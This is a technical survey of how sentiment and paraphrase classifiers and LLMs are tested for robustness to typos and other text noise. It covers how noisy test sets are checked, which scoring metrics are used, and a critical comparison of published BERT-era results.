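Replaced letters are harder to read than swapped ones. In a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues cite, reading took twice as long when some letters inside words were replaced with similar-looking ones, as in "pncblem" for "problem". It took four times as long when the first letters were replaced with dissimilar ones, as in "fyoblem", and comprehension suffered too. Evidence that people can read words with swapped letters therefore doesn't justify a test that replaces letters at the same rate.

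### Checking a noisy test set

The simplest precaution is to limit the number of edits. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) describes a sentiment test that adds typos to only one word, so that readers can still understand the review. Eger and Benz don't remove vowels from words of three letters or fewer. Such limits keep a text readable, but they can't guarantee that its label stays correct, since one edit can turn "treat" into "threat".

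A dictionary check catches many of the remaining problems. After each edit, the program looks up the new word in a word list. If the word is there, the program undoes the edit and tries another. The list should include names, or the check will miss edits that produce a name such as "Iraq". The program can also protect negations, numbers and words such as "US" from any change.

The disadvantage is that real-word errors are common in writing, so a test without them is less noisy than real text. A researcher who wants to keep these errors can use the dictionary to flag them for a person to check.

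Researchers also use automatic similarity scores. In *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations*, Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) tested sentiment and paraphrase classifiers in Indian languages and required altered texts to stay similar to the originals, with a threshold of 0.6. Some of their scores compare sequences of letters, while others use a language model to compare meaning. Participants found the altered texts hard to tell from the originals.

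However, an edit can be hard to notice and still change the label. "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" differs by only one word from "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" Similarity scores are probably better at finding garbled text than at finding small changes that reverse the answer.

Human reviewers can find both changes in meaning and unreadable text. A reviewer who compares the original with the altered text will easily spot a missing "not", but may overestimate how readable the altered text is. It is best to also have a reviewer label the altered text without seeing the original, which can show whether it is readable.

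Reviewers may also correct errors in a text without noticing. Huang and Staub describe experiments in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often understood that the daughter had received the candle. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* raises the possibility that readers silently correct agreement errors too. This makes people unreliable at checking whether a program applied its edits correctly, though it is not a problem when their task is to choose a label.

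A random sample is usually enough for a first check. If reviewers find no wrong labels in 200 texts, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, because a rate that high would produce at least one wrong label in about 95% of such samples. If they find any, the researcher can check all of the riskiest cases, such as duplicate pairs and typos that form real words.

The most informative check is a human baseline, which measures how accurately people perform the task on the noisy texts. It should include clean texts, because people make mistakes on those too. Keller and colleagues asked 27 crowd workers to restore noisy sentences from STS-B and included some clean ones. The workers made quite a few copying mistakes on the clean sentences and had particular trouble with fully scrambled words. A baseline should also use the same task as the model, because restoring a sentence is harder than labelling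 it. A reader can recognize praise without working out every word.

Suppose people choose the correct label for 96% of clean reviews and 93% of noisy ones. Their accuracy falls by three percentage points, so a model whose accuracy also falls by three points handles the noise about as well as they do.

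## How a noise test is run and scored

A noise test compares a model's answers to clean and noisy versions of the same texts. Researchers score the comparison in several ways, and the same answers can look fairly stable under one score and unstable under another.

### The steps of a test

A typical test has five steps:

1. Choose the clean inputs.
2. Choose a perturbation and a noise level.
3. Create several noisy versions of each input, with a different random seed for each.
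4. Run the model on the clean and noisy versions with the same settings.
5. Compare the answers.

The clean inputs should include some that the model gets wrong. If a researcher keeps only the ones it gets right, noise has no wrong answers to correct, so it can lower accuracy but not raise it.

Noise levels are easier to compare if each one adds noise to the one before. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, put keyboard typos in about 5% of the words of French texts, then added more until about 10% of the words had one. Because the heavier version keeps every typo in the lighter one, any further loss of accuracy comes from the added typos and not from a different choice of words. It is also fairest to give every model the same noisy texts, as *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) does on SST-2 with typo rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40%.

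A test needs several noisy versions of the text because a random typo may land on "awful" in one version and on "the" in another. The result from a single version therefore reflects luck as well as the model's robustness.

With an LLM, the instruction should stay the same across versions, unless the test is about noise in the instruction. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) turned replies into labels by asking models for only the final answer, then ignoring differences in capitals and surrounding spaces. Otherwise, "Positive" and "positive" would count as different answers.

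### The invariance test

The simplest comparison is CheckList's invariance test, which a model passes if its prediction stays the same after a change to the input that doesn't affect the correct label. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the prediction changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for testing programs whose correct output is hard to determine. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 40°, for example, can still check that a calculator gives the same value for 140°.

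The test needs no labels because it compares the model's prediction for the original text with its prediction for the altered text. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on unlabelled tweets about airlines, and a company could run it on last week's customer messages. The alteration must still leave the correct label unchanged.

If the noise doesn't change the correct label, two different answers can't both be right, so the model's error rates on clean and noisy text must add up to at least the failure rate. A low failure rate doesn't show that the model is accurate, because the model may give the same wrong answer to both versions.

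Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. For classifiers trained on only two labels, they treat a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as "neutral". Without the threshold, a move from 0.66 to 0.67 would count as a failure because the label changes from neutral to positive. The threshold can lower a failure rate but not raise it, so a fair comparison of two models requires the same rule for both.

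### A worked example

The table shows a sentiment classifier's answers to ten invented reviews. Each review has a clean version and four noisy ones. A "+" means the classifier answered "positive", and a "−" means it answered "negative".

| Review | Correct label | Clean | Noisy 1 | Noisy 2 | Noisy 3 | Noisy 4 | Noisy versions right | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 4 | 0 |
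| 2 | − | − | − | − | − | − | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | − | − | − | − | − | − | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | + | + | + | − | + | + | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | − | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | + | + | + | − | − | + | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | − | − | − | + | − | + | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | + | − | + | + | − | − | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |

The model classifies 8 of the 10 clean reviews correctly and 28 of the 40 noisy versions. Its score varies a lot between draws, with 9 reviews correct in the first noisy set and 5 in the second. A researcher who made only the first draw would conclude that noise improves the model's accuracy.

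These answers give the following scores:

| Score | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − noisy accuracy | 0.80 − 0.70 | 10 points |
| Failure rate | changed answers ÷ noisy versions | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − noisy accuracy ÷ clean accuracy | 1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.80 | 12.5% |
| Normalised Cohen's h | (2/π) × (arcsin √noisy − arcsin √clean), averaged over reviews | −1.17 ÷ 10 | −0.12 |
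| Absolute Cohen's h | The same, ignoring minus signs | 2.17 ÷ 10 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | inputs with the same answer to all versions ÷ inputs | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |

The performance drop rate is the accuracy lost to noise as a share of clean accuracy. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced it for attacks on prompts, to compare datasets and models that differ in clean accuracy. Other papers use the same formula under other names. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), for example, calls it the "Robustness Degradation Index" and also combines the results at several noise levels into one figure.

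A relative loss can understate the damage when random guessing scores well above zero. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that falls from 90% to 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, but its performance drop rate is only 44%.

Cohen's h is a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. For each review, it compares the share of correct answers on the clean version, which is 0 or 1, with the share on the noisy versions. Dividing by π limits the result to the range −1 to 1, and a negative value means accuracy fell. Reviews 5 and 6 score −0.33 each, reviews 7 and 8 score −0.5 each, and review 9, where noise raised accuracy, scores +0.5. The other five score 0.

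### The problem with performance drop rate

Ackerman and colleagues proposed Cohen's h because the performance drop rate treats falls and rises differently. The table shows their example of a large change in each direction, along with a rise from 0.

| Change in accuracy | Performance drop rate | Normalised Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 to 0.1 | 87.5% | −0.5 |
| From 0.1 to 0.8 | −700% | +0.5 |
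| From 0 to 0.5 | Undefined | +0.5 |

If accuracy fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in one case and rose from 0.1 to 0.8 in another, average accuracy would stay the same, but the average performance drop rate would be −306%, which looks like a large improvement. With Cohen's h, the two changes would cancel out.

The performance drop rate is undefined when the clean score is 0, because the formula divides by that score. This happens often in classification, where every wrong answer to a clean text scores 0. In the worked example, the rate is undefined for review 9. Averaging over the other nine reviews gives 16.7%, compared with 12.5% for the whole set, because the average leaves out the only review that noise helped.

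*PromptRobust* avoids this problem by adding up the scores for the whole dataset before dividing. The two versions share a name, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues invert the fraction, writing 1 − clean ÷ noisy, which would give −14% for the ten reviews. This is probably a mistake, since they also say that a higher value means greater sensitivity.

Cohen's h has its own drawback, which is that it gives different scores to equal losses of accuracy. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 scores about −0.30, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores only about −0.14. This is because a difference of a given size is statistically easier to detect near 0 or 1. The plain accuracy drop is more useful to a company that wants to know how many more customers will get a wrong answer.

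### Why accuracy can stay flat while answers change

Random noise can correct a wrong answer as well as break a right one. If a model scores the wrong label only slightly higher than the right one, a small change in the text may reverse the order. In the worked example, noise breaks six answers and corrects two. The accuracy drop is therefore 4 of 40, but the failure rate is 8 of 40 because it counts both kinds of change.

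Suppose the model had also answered all four noisy versions of review 10 correctly. Noisy accuracy would then be 80%, the same as clean accuracy, but 12 of the 40 answers would differ from the clean ones. Tran describes a real case in which a program replaced words with ones people confuse them with, such as "their" with "there". Accuracy on a set of science questions hardly changed for any model, but about fifty of each model's answers changed.

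Averaging Cohen's h hides changes in the same way, because positive and negative values cancel. Ackerman and colleagues therefore also average the absolute values. By the usual rules of thumb, adjusted for the division by π, a value between 0.06 and 0.16 is small and one between 0.16 and 0.25 is medium. For the ten reviews, the signed average is −0.12 and the absolute average is 0.22, which means a small loss of accuracy but a medium amount of change.

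Reporting broken and corrected answers separately is most informative. A company that only counts errors across thousands of reviews may care mainly about the difference between the two counts, but a customer who asks the same question twice and gets two different answers is affected by every change.

### Consistency over many versions

Consistency is a stricter measure, because a single different answer makes an input inconsistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues define it as

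consistency = (inputs for which all versions receive the same answer) ÷ (all inputs)

In the worked example, the model's answers are consistent for reviews 1 to 4 and review 10, although its answer for review 10 is always wrong. It gets only reviews 1 to 4 right every time, so its worst-case accuracy over these five versions is 40%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 24 versions of each input, combining two wordings of the prompt, either two or four solved examples, three noise conditions and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM chooses its words. The noise conditions were no noise, each space replaced with another character such as a tab, and a random string added before and after the prompt. Their score therefore measures general stability rather than robustness to typos.

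Even an accurate model would rarely be consistent over so many versions if its errors were independent. A model that is right 96% of the time on each version would be right on all 24 with a probability of

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

At 80% accuracy, the probability falls below 1%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this calculation to set a chance baseline, which ranged from 33% to 54% for their models on the IMDB reviews. The models were far more consistent than this baseline.

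A model can beat this baseline fairly easily because errors are rarely independent. A sarcastic review, for example, is harder than a plain one in every version. The model in the worked example is right on 72% of the 50 texts, so the baseline for five versions is about 20%. Its consistency of 50% is well above that, even though noise changes its answer to half of the reviews.

The baseline also depends on the number of versions. At 96% accuracy, it is 82% for five versions and 38% for 24, so a consistency of 80% would be unremarkable with five versions but impressive with 24.

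*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures brittleness differently. It divides the variance of right and wrong answers into a part that comes from some inputs being harder than others and a part that comes from different versions of the same input. The brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. For the ten reviews, the total variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202 and the average variance within a review is 0.104, so the score is 52%.

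This score describes where errors come from, not how many there are, so it is useful only alongside accuracy. If the model had made only one error in the 50 texts, its brittleness score would have risen to 82%, even though the model would have been much more reliable.

### What makes results hard to compare

Kumar and Mishra (2025) note in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that robustness research has no unified metrics or benchmarks. Tran points out that even "typos" can mean different edits in different studies. Two tests with the same score can also differ in other ways.

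Since one typo matters more in a short text than in a long one, a paper should report the share of words or characters that changed. A result at one noise level is also a poor guide to results at another. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos to prompts, but rose and fell irregularly as they added spaces or newlines at the beginning and end.

Suppose one draw of typos on 500 reviews makes 25 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about √40 ÷ 500, or 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the typos may have had no overall effect.

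Several versions of the same input are not independent observations, because the versions of a hard review tend to fail together. Ackerman and colleagues deal with this by bootstrapping. They calculate one score for each input together with all its versions, randomly draw inputs with replacement many times, and measure how much the average varies. Treating the 40 noisy texts in the worked example as 40 separate reviews would make the result look more certain than it is.

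An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it should always choose the most probable next token. Small rounding differences on the servers can change which token ranks first when the top candidates are nearly tied. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that accuracy can differ by a few points between runs with the same settings, especially in reasoning models, where an early difference can alter a long chain of thought. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation between runs was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

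Typos tend to change close decisions. Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model had answered correctly and sorted them by the gap in probability between the model's two most probable answers. In all six models, the quarter of questions with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong.

A researcher can measure how much answers vary without typos by running the clean texts twice. If 3% of answers differ between the two clean runs and 5% differ between the clean and noisy runs, typos probably account for about 2 of the 5 percentage points. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they describe the variation they measured as an upper limit on the effect of noise.

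An average over types of noise can hide large differences between them. Romanou and colleagues divided their perturbations into four groups and recorded the largest loss in each. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, these losses averaged 6.6 points, but the loss was 16.5 points for extra characters before and after the prompt and 0.6 points for paraphrases. Someone whose users rarely add stray characters would learn little from the average.

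Recording the largest loss also gives a group with more perturbations more chances to produce a bad result. The choice of perturbation can determine which model looks best. Among six open-weight models, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

### Confidence on noisy text

Many classifiers report a probability with each answer, and a company may use this probability to send uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Noise can make a model less accurate without making it less confident.

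The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A low ECE can hide problems in individual bins. In one bin, Qwen3-14B's average confidence was about 46% on both clean and noisy French text, but its accuracy fell from 51% on the clean text to 34% on the noisy text. The model went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident in that bin, yet its overall ECE improved from 6.5 to 6.0 points.

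Yu and colleagues report accuracy and the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The Brier score got worse for all six models as noise increased. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but their Brier scores didn't always worsen less.

Answers can also change without a clear effect on calibration. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of characters changed 17% of a small model's predictions and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to 9, so the increase may be due to chance.

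Developers can correct a model's confidence with a formula fitted to examples with known answers. In Yu and colleagues' French test, a correction fitted to clean text worked well on noisy text, reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma-3-27B from 16.6 to 3.1 points at the higher noise level. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a more mixed result for text in capitals, which lowered a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 17 to 26 points. A correction fitted to clean text brought the ECE back down to 17 points, and one fitted to text in capitals brought it down to 12. The noise in the French test lowered the models' accuracy by less than 2 points, which may be why the clean-text correction was enough.

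### Software for noise tests

Researchers no longer have to write their own noise generators. Several free tools cover different parts of the test:

- **CheckList** creates typos and other changes, runs invariance tests and displays the failures. Users can save a set of tests and apply it to another model.
- **NL-Augmenter** is a collection of 117 text changes and 23 filters that researchers contributed. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, describe settings for the random seed and the maximum number of versions per text. The filters select part of a dataset, such as short texts, so a researcher can check whether length affects the result. The tool measures average-case accuracy.
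- **perturber** applies one change at a time and returns only the altered text, so the user supplies the model and the scoring. The same seed always produces the same text, except for changes that an LLM writes.
- **Brittlebench** adds noise to existing benchmarks, runs the models and scores their answers.

None of these tools guarantees that the correct label still applies after the text is changed. When Tran tried perturber on six sample texts, an LLM judge rated only 74% of the word-level changes as keeping the meaning. Users therefore need to check a sample by hand. They should also publish the noisy texts along with the seed, because a later version of the software may produce different texts from the same seed.

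## What the tests found in fine-tuned sentiment and paraphrase classifiers

Most noise tests on fine-tuned classifiers date from 2020 and 2021, when BERT and related models were the usual choice for sentiment and paraphrase tasks. Researchers consistently found that typos cause errors, but they disagree about how many. Estimates for a single typo in a short text differ by a factor of about three, and two teams that applied the same noise rule to the same model got very different scores.

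### The effect of one typo

The mildest results come from CheckList. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring characters in unlabelled tweets to airlines and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. They tested services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. They also ran the test on Quora question pairs, using BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned for that task.

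| Model | Sentiment predictions changed | Quora predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.6% | – |
| Google | 10.2% | – |
| Amazon | 10.4% | – |
| BERT | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| RoBERTa | 3.8% | 12.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa had learned to classify sentiment only from movie reviews, yet typos in tweets changed their predictions less often than they changed those of the paid services. This comparison may overstate the two models' robustness to typos. Their training data had only the labels "positive" and "negative", and they failed to recognize most neutral sentences in another test, so a typo had fewer ways to change their predictions.

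Typos were a fairly small problem compared with others in the same test suite. Adding a random web address or user name changed 7 to 25% of the sentiment predictions. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services and BERT were wrong about 85% of the time or more.

Moradi and Samwald found much larger losses from equally small changes. They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another relative of BERT. They also tested ELMo, a 2018 model that builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. The table gives their results for BERT and ELMo with at most one change per text. The sentiment figures are percentages of correct answers. The similarity figures, from STS-B, are correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100.

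| Change | BERT, sentiment | ELMo, sentiment | BERT, similarity | ELMo, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 80.7 |
| Extra letter | 77.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| Missing letter | 75.6 | 79.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| Neighbouring key | 75.5 | 76.2 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Swapped letters | 78.3 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 73.8 |
| Repeated letter | 77.9 | 78.4 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| Common misspelling | 62.0 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 67.0 |
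| Changed case | 76.7 | 79.1 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| Repeated word | 87.6 | 80.6 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Agreement error | 88.2 | 84.6 | 75.2 | 73.2 |

Averaged over the seven character-level rules, BERT lost 17.4 points on sentiment, RoBERTa 18.4 and XLNet 17.0, but ELMo only 11.2. Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo lost less because it works from characters. But ELMo was less accurate on clean text, so on noisy text it was only about 1.5 points ahead of BERT. On similarity, ELMo lost 9.2 points and the others lost 9.8 to 10.5, but ELMo still scored lower than they did on noisy text.

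Word errors that leave the spelling intact did much less harm to sentiment classification than misspellings did. Repeating a whole word lowered BERT's score by 4.6 points, while repeating one letter lowered it by 14.3. On similarity, the two errors lowered the score by about the same amount.

In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) put typos in randomly chosen words in sentences from the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank. One typo per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%, and four lowered it to 67.1%.

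### Why the estimates differ

The table compares BERT's results on sentiment. It includes two experiments with a higher noise level. At 5% of characters, an average SST-2 sentence has about five wrong letters.

| Source | Text | Noise | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Airline tweets | One swap | 5.2% of predictions changed |
| Sun and colleagues | Review sentences | One typo in a random word | Accuracy down 6.8 points |
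| Moradi and Samwald | Review sentences | At most one swap | Accuracy down 13.9 points |
| Bagla and colleagues | Review sentences | 5% of characters | F1 down 3.8 points |
| Kumar and colleagues | Review sentences | 5% of characters | F1 down 9 points |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. CheckList does not count a changed prediction if the probability moved by 0.1 or less, which lowers its figure. But accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of answers that changed, so at least 13.9% of BERT's answers must have changed in Moradi and Samwald's swap test, more than two and a half times the CheckList rate. The texts also differ. Tweets contain words that should not affect sentiment, such as the airline's user name, although one published failure came from a swap that changed "@JetBlue" to "@JeBtlue".

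Sun and colleagues' typos were not fully random, because their program chose the word at random but, according to its published steps, tried several typos in that word and kept the most harmful. Consistent with this, ten typos per sentence reduced accuracy to 39.3%, well below the roughly 50% that guessing would achieve. Random noise can reduce a two-label classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing, but not reliably below it. The loss of 6.8 points is therefore probably an upper limit on how much one truly random typo would lower this model's accuracy on these sentences.

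Moradi and Samwald's losses are about twice that limit, although they didn't select typos for harm. They used a larger, cased version of BERT, but it is hard to see why that would double the damage. Their results are also strange in other ways:

- The first change does nearly all the harm. With at most one change per text, BERT lost 17.4 points on average, and raising the maximum to four added only 3.9. In Sun and colleagues' test, each of the first four typos cost a further 5 to 8 points.
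- Common misspellings did the most damage, although BERT is more likely to have met them in pretraining and the rule leaves any text without a listed word unchanged.
- Changing the case of one word cost BERT 15.5 points. In the clinical-notes research on cased and uncased models, capitalizing every word of an inference dataset cost cased BERT 36 to 38.

The early flattening appears in all of the paper's five tasks. It may be because the clean and noisy runs differed in something besides the typos, but nothing in the paper confirms this. Unreadable texts can't explain it, since participants in the user study understood 94% of a sample.

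Moradi and Samwald's sentiment scores almost certainly come from two-label classification, although they probably mistakenly describe the data as having five labels. They list 8,544 training, 1,101 development and 2,210 test reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which are the sizes for the five-label version. The two-label version that Sun and colleagues used has 6,920, 872 and 1,821. But Moradi and Samwald's scores on clean text, 92.2% for BERT and 94.0% for RoBERTa, are almost the same as the 92.7% and 94.8% that Ribeiro and colleagues reached with two labels. With five labels, models of that generation usually got only a little over half right, because "positive" and "very positive" are easy to confuse.

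Having only two labels makes the large losses harder to explain, because a typo causes an error only if it makes the classifier mistake praise for criticism or the reverse. With five labels, moving a review from "very positive" to "positive" would be enough.

Moradi and Samwald's figures are therefore more useful for comparing models and types of noise than for estimating the effect of one typo. One random typo per one-sentence review probably lowered a 2020 BERT classifier's score by no more than about seven points.

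### Higher noise levels

Kumar and colleagues replaced up to 22.5% of characters with keyboard neighbours and fine-tuned BERT on the altered text. A year later, Bagla and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same replacement rule and version of BERT, then extended it to other models. The sentiment scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's "positive" answers that are right with the share of positive reviews that it labels positive. The similarity scores are correlations with human judgements.

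| Characters replaced | IMDB, 2020 | IMDB, 2021 | SST-2, 2020 | SST-2, 2021 | STS-B, 2020 | STS-B, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The two experiments gave fairly similar results on STS-B up to 10% noise, but not on sentiment. On IMDB with 20% noise, BERT was close to useless in one experiment and still quite good in the other. The later paper shares two of the 2020 paper's three authors but doesn't mention the discrepancy.

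Different training settings, such as the maximum input length, could explain why the 2020 and 2021 results disagree, but neither paper gives that length. Typos break words into more tokens, so a low limit would cut off more of a long review as noise increased. The 2021 results deserve more weight because the other three models in that experiment also scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on IMDB at 20% noise. They cast doubt on the 2020 claim that BERT drops to chance level when 15 to 17% of characters are wrong.

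In both experiments, the researchers added noise to the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test texts, so the models were trained on text with many typos. The scores show how well a classifier can learn from noisy text, not how well one trained on clean reviews handles typos. A classifier trained on clean reviews would probably do worse at the same noise level.

Only Kumar and colleagues' lowest noise level, 2.5%, is close to ordinary typing on a phone. At that level, BERT's score fell by 3 points on SST-2, 5 on STS-B and 8 on IMDB, though the later experiment suggests that the IMDB figure overestimates the loss.

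RoBERTa did best among the four models that Bagla and colleagues tested on these datasets. It led at every noise level on IMDB and STS-B, and up to 15% noise on SST-2, after which BERT was slightly ahead. The gap was widest on STS-B, the sentence similarity dataset. With 10% of characters wrong, RoBERTa's correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.62 for BERT, 0.59 for ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and 0.57 for XLNet. They did not establish why. CheckList also found RoBERTa more stable than BERT, but in Moradi and Samwald's tests RoBERTa's performance fell slightly more than BERT's.

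### Capitals, spaces and leetspeak on their own

Few studies report accuracy for these three kinds of noise separately. Dhole and colleagues include rules for all three in their collection of text changes, but they mostly report averages over broad categories. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2020) groups extra spaces with emojis, symbols and other clutter under "text noise". For missing spaces, the nearest result is still Eger and Benz's test on abusive comments.

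The best separate comparison is indirect. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, measured how easily a model learns to detect each kind of noise:

1. They gave every training text a random label, 0 or 1, regardless of its content.
2. They added one kind of noise to some or all of the texts labelled 1.
3. They trained a model to predict the labels. Since the labels were random, the noise was the only useful clue.
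4. They compared the model's accuracy on noisy and clean versions of test texts labelled 1. A large difference meant that the model had learned to spot the noise.

They repeated this with different shares of noisy training texts and combined the results into one score. Separately, they trained ordinary classifiers on clean text and measured how much each kind of noise lowered their accuracy. Across four models and eight kinds of noise, the kinds that models detected most easily tended to lower accuracy the most.

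The table shows the detection scores on IMDB. Higher scores mean easier detection. The average also covers RoBERTa, XLNet and an older type of network.

| Noise | BERT | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing and extra spaces | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Keyboard typos | 1.79 | 1.58 |
| Random capitals | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Accented and other look-alike letters | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| Leetspeak | 1.82 | 2.07 |

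This suggests that whitespace errors do the least harm and leetspeak or look-alike letters do the most. It is only a rough guide, because detectability doesn't translate directly into lost accuracy, and for BERT, leetspeak scored barely higher than typos. The leetspeak was also unusually heavy. One example turns "then" into "t43n" and "would" into "30uld", using digits that many readers would not connect with the letters they replace.

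Dhole and colleagues report that replacing letters with look-alikes lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 94% to 56%, and BERT's on Quora pairs from 92% to 69%. The look-alikes include accented characters that seldom appear in English words, so these losses can't be used to estimate those from ordinary leetspeak.

### Which words matter

A typo does far more harm in some words than in others. Sun and colleagues ranked the words in each sentence by gradient, which measures how much a small change in the model's internal representation of a word would change its error. One typo in the highest-ranked word lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. One typo in the lowest-ranked word lowered it only to 91.7%, and even ten typos in low-ranked words lowered it only to 83.9%.

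The same ranking is another reason to doubt the largest single-typo estimates. If a typo causes a loss of either 1.2 points, when it falls in an unimportant word, or 23.9 points, when it falls in the most important one, then an average loss of 15 points would require about 60% of random typos to fall in words as important as the top one, which is unlikely in an 18-word sentence.

People who proofread quickly may miss the typos most likely to mislead BERT. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot errors in 100 sentences. When each sentence had five typos, the participants noticed errors in an average of 41 sentences if the typos were in words unimportant to the classifier, but in only 19 if they were in important words. The researchers think that misspellings of very common words, such as "ut" for "it", look especially strange.

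Desai and colleagues found a similar difference by deleting words from the input to two older kinds of classifier. They ranked the words with LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Deleting a random word from each SST-2 sentence lowered the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text forwards and backwards, from 89.5% to 84.7%. Deleting the word that LIME ranked highest lowered it to 77.0%. With FastText, a simpler model, the choice of word changed accuracy by only half a percentage point.

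These experiments measured how important words were to a model. In sentiment analysis, it is natural to infer that the important words are mostly opinion words, such as "awful" or "charming", but words can also rank highly because of accidental patterns in the training data.

*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022) removed whole classes of words, such as nouns, from test sentences. On SST-2, RoBERTa often still gave the right answer, even when the remaining text made no sense. The paper then applied a tool that detects sentiment from individual words to the 761 sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly without nouns. The tool found the right sentiment in 383 of them, about half. A simple count of opinion words therefore explains many of the correct answers, but not the rest.

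### Short and long texts

A fixed number of errors reduces classifier performance more on short texts than on long ones. Desai and colleagues altered up to eight words per text, and the losses were far greater on SST-2, where texts average 18 words, than on IMDB, where they average 233. On SST-2, FastText lost as much as 11.1 points and the LSTM as much as 37.9. The effect was clearest when words were deleted. Removing eight random words lowered the LSTM's score by 13.3 points on SST-2 but only 2.1 on IMDB.

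Long texts lose most of their advantage when they contain the same share of errors as short ones. With 5% of characters wrong, the four models in Bagla and colleagues' experiment lost an average of 2.4 points on the longer IMDB texts and 3.9 on the shorter SST-2 texts. With 25% wrong, they lost 16.5 and 19.6.

Both comparisons are measurements, but the datasets differ in more than length. IMDB contains complete reviews by people with strong opinions, while SST-2 contains single sentences, some of them subtle. It is plausible that typos affect classifiers less on long reviews because these contain more opinion words, but this is still an inference. A direct test would shorten the same reviews step by step and add the same number of typos to each version.

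### Pairs of texts

In CheckList, swapping two adjacent characters changed BERT's prediction more than three times as often on Quora question pairs as on tweets. On the question pairs, the swap changed BERT's predictions slightly more often than replacing words with synonyms, which changed 13.1% of them. For RoBERTa, the two edits had nearly the same effect. Some of this instability is unrelated to spelling, since reversing the order of the two questions changed 4.4% of BERT's predictions and 2.2% of RoBERTa's.

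Performance on sentence similarity also fell quickly. In the 2021 experiment, replacing 10% of characters lowered BERT's correlation on STS-B by 27 points and its F1 on SST-2 by 7 points. These drops are not directly comparable because correlation and F1 are different scales. Any shift in a similarity score can affect the correlation, while a sentiment classifier can become less certain without changing its answer, which leaves F1 the same.

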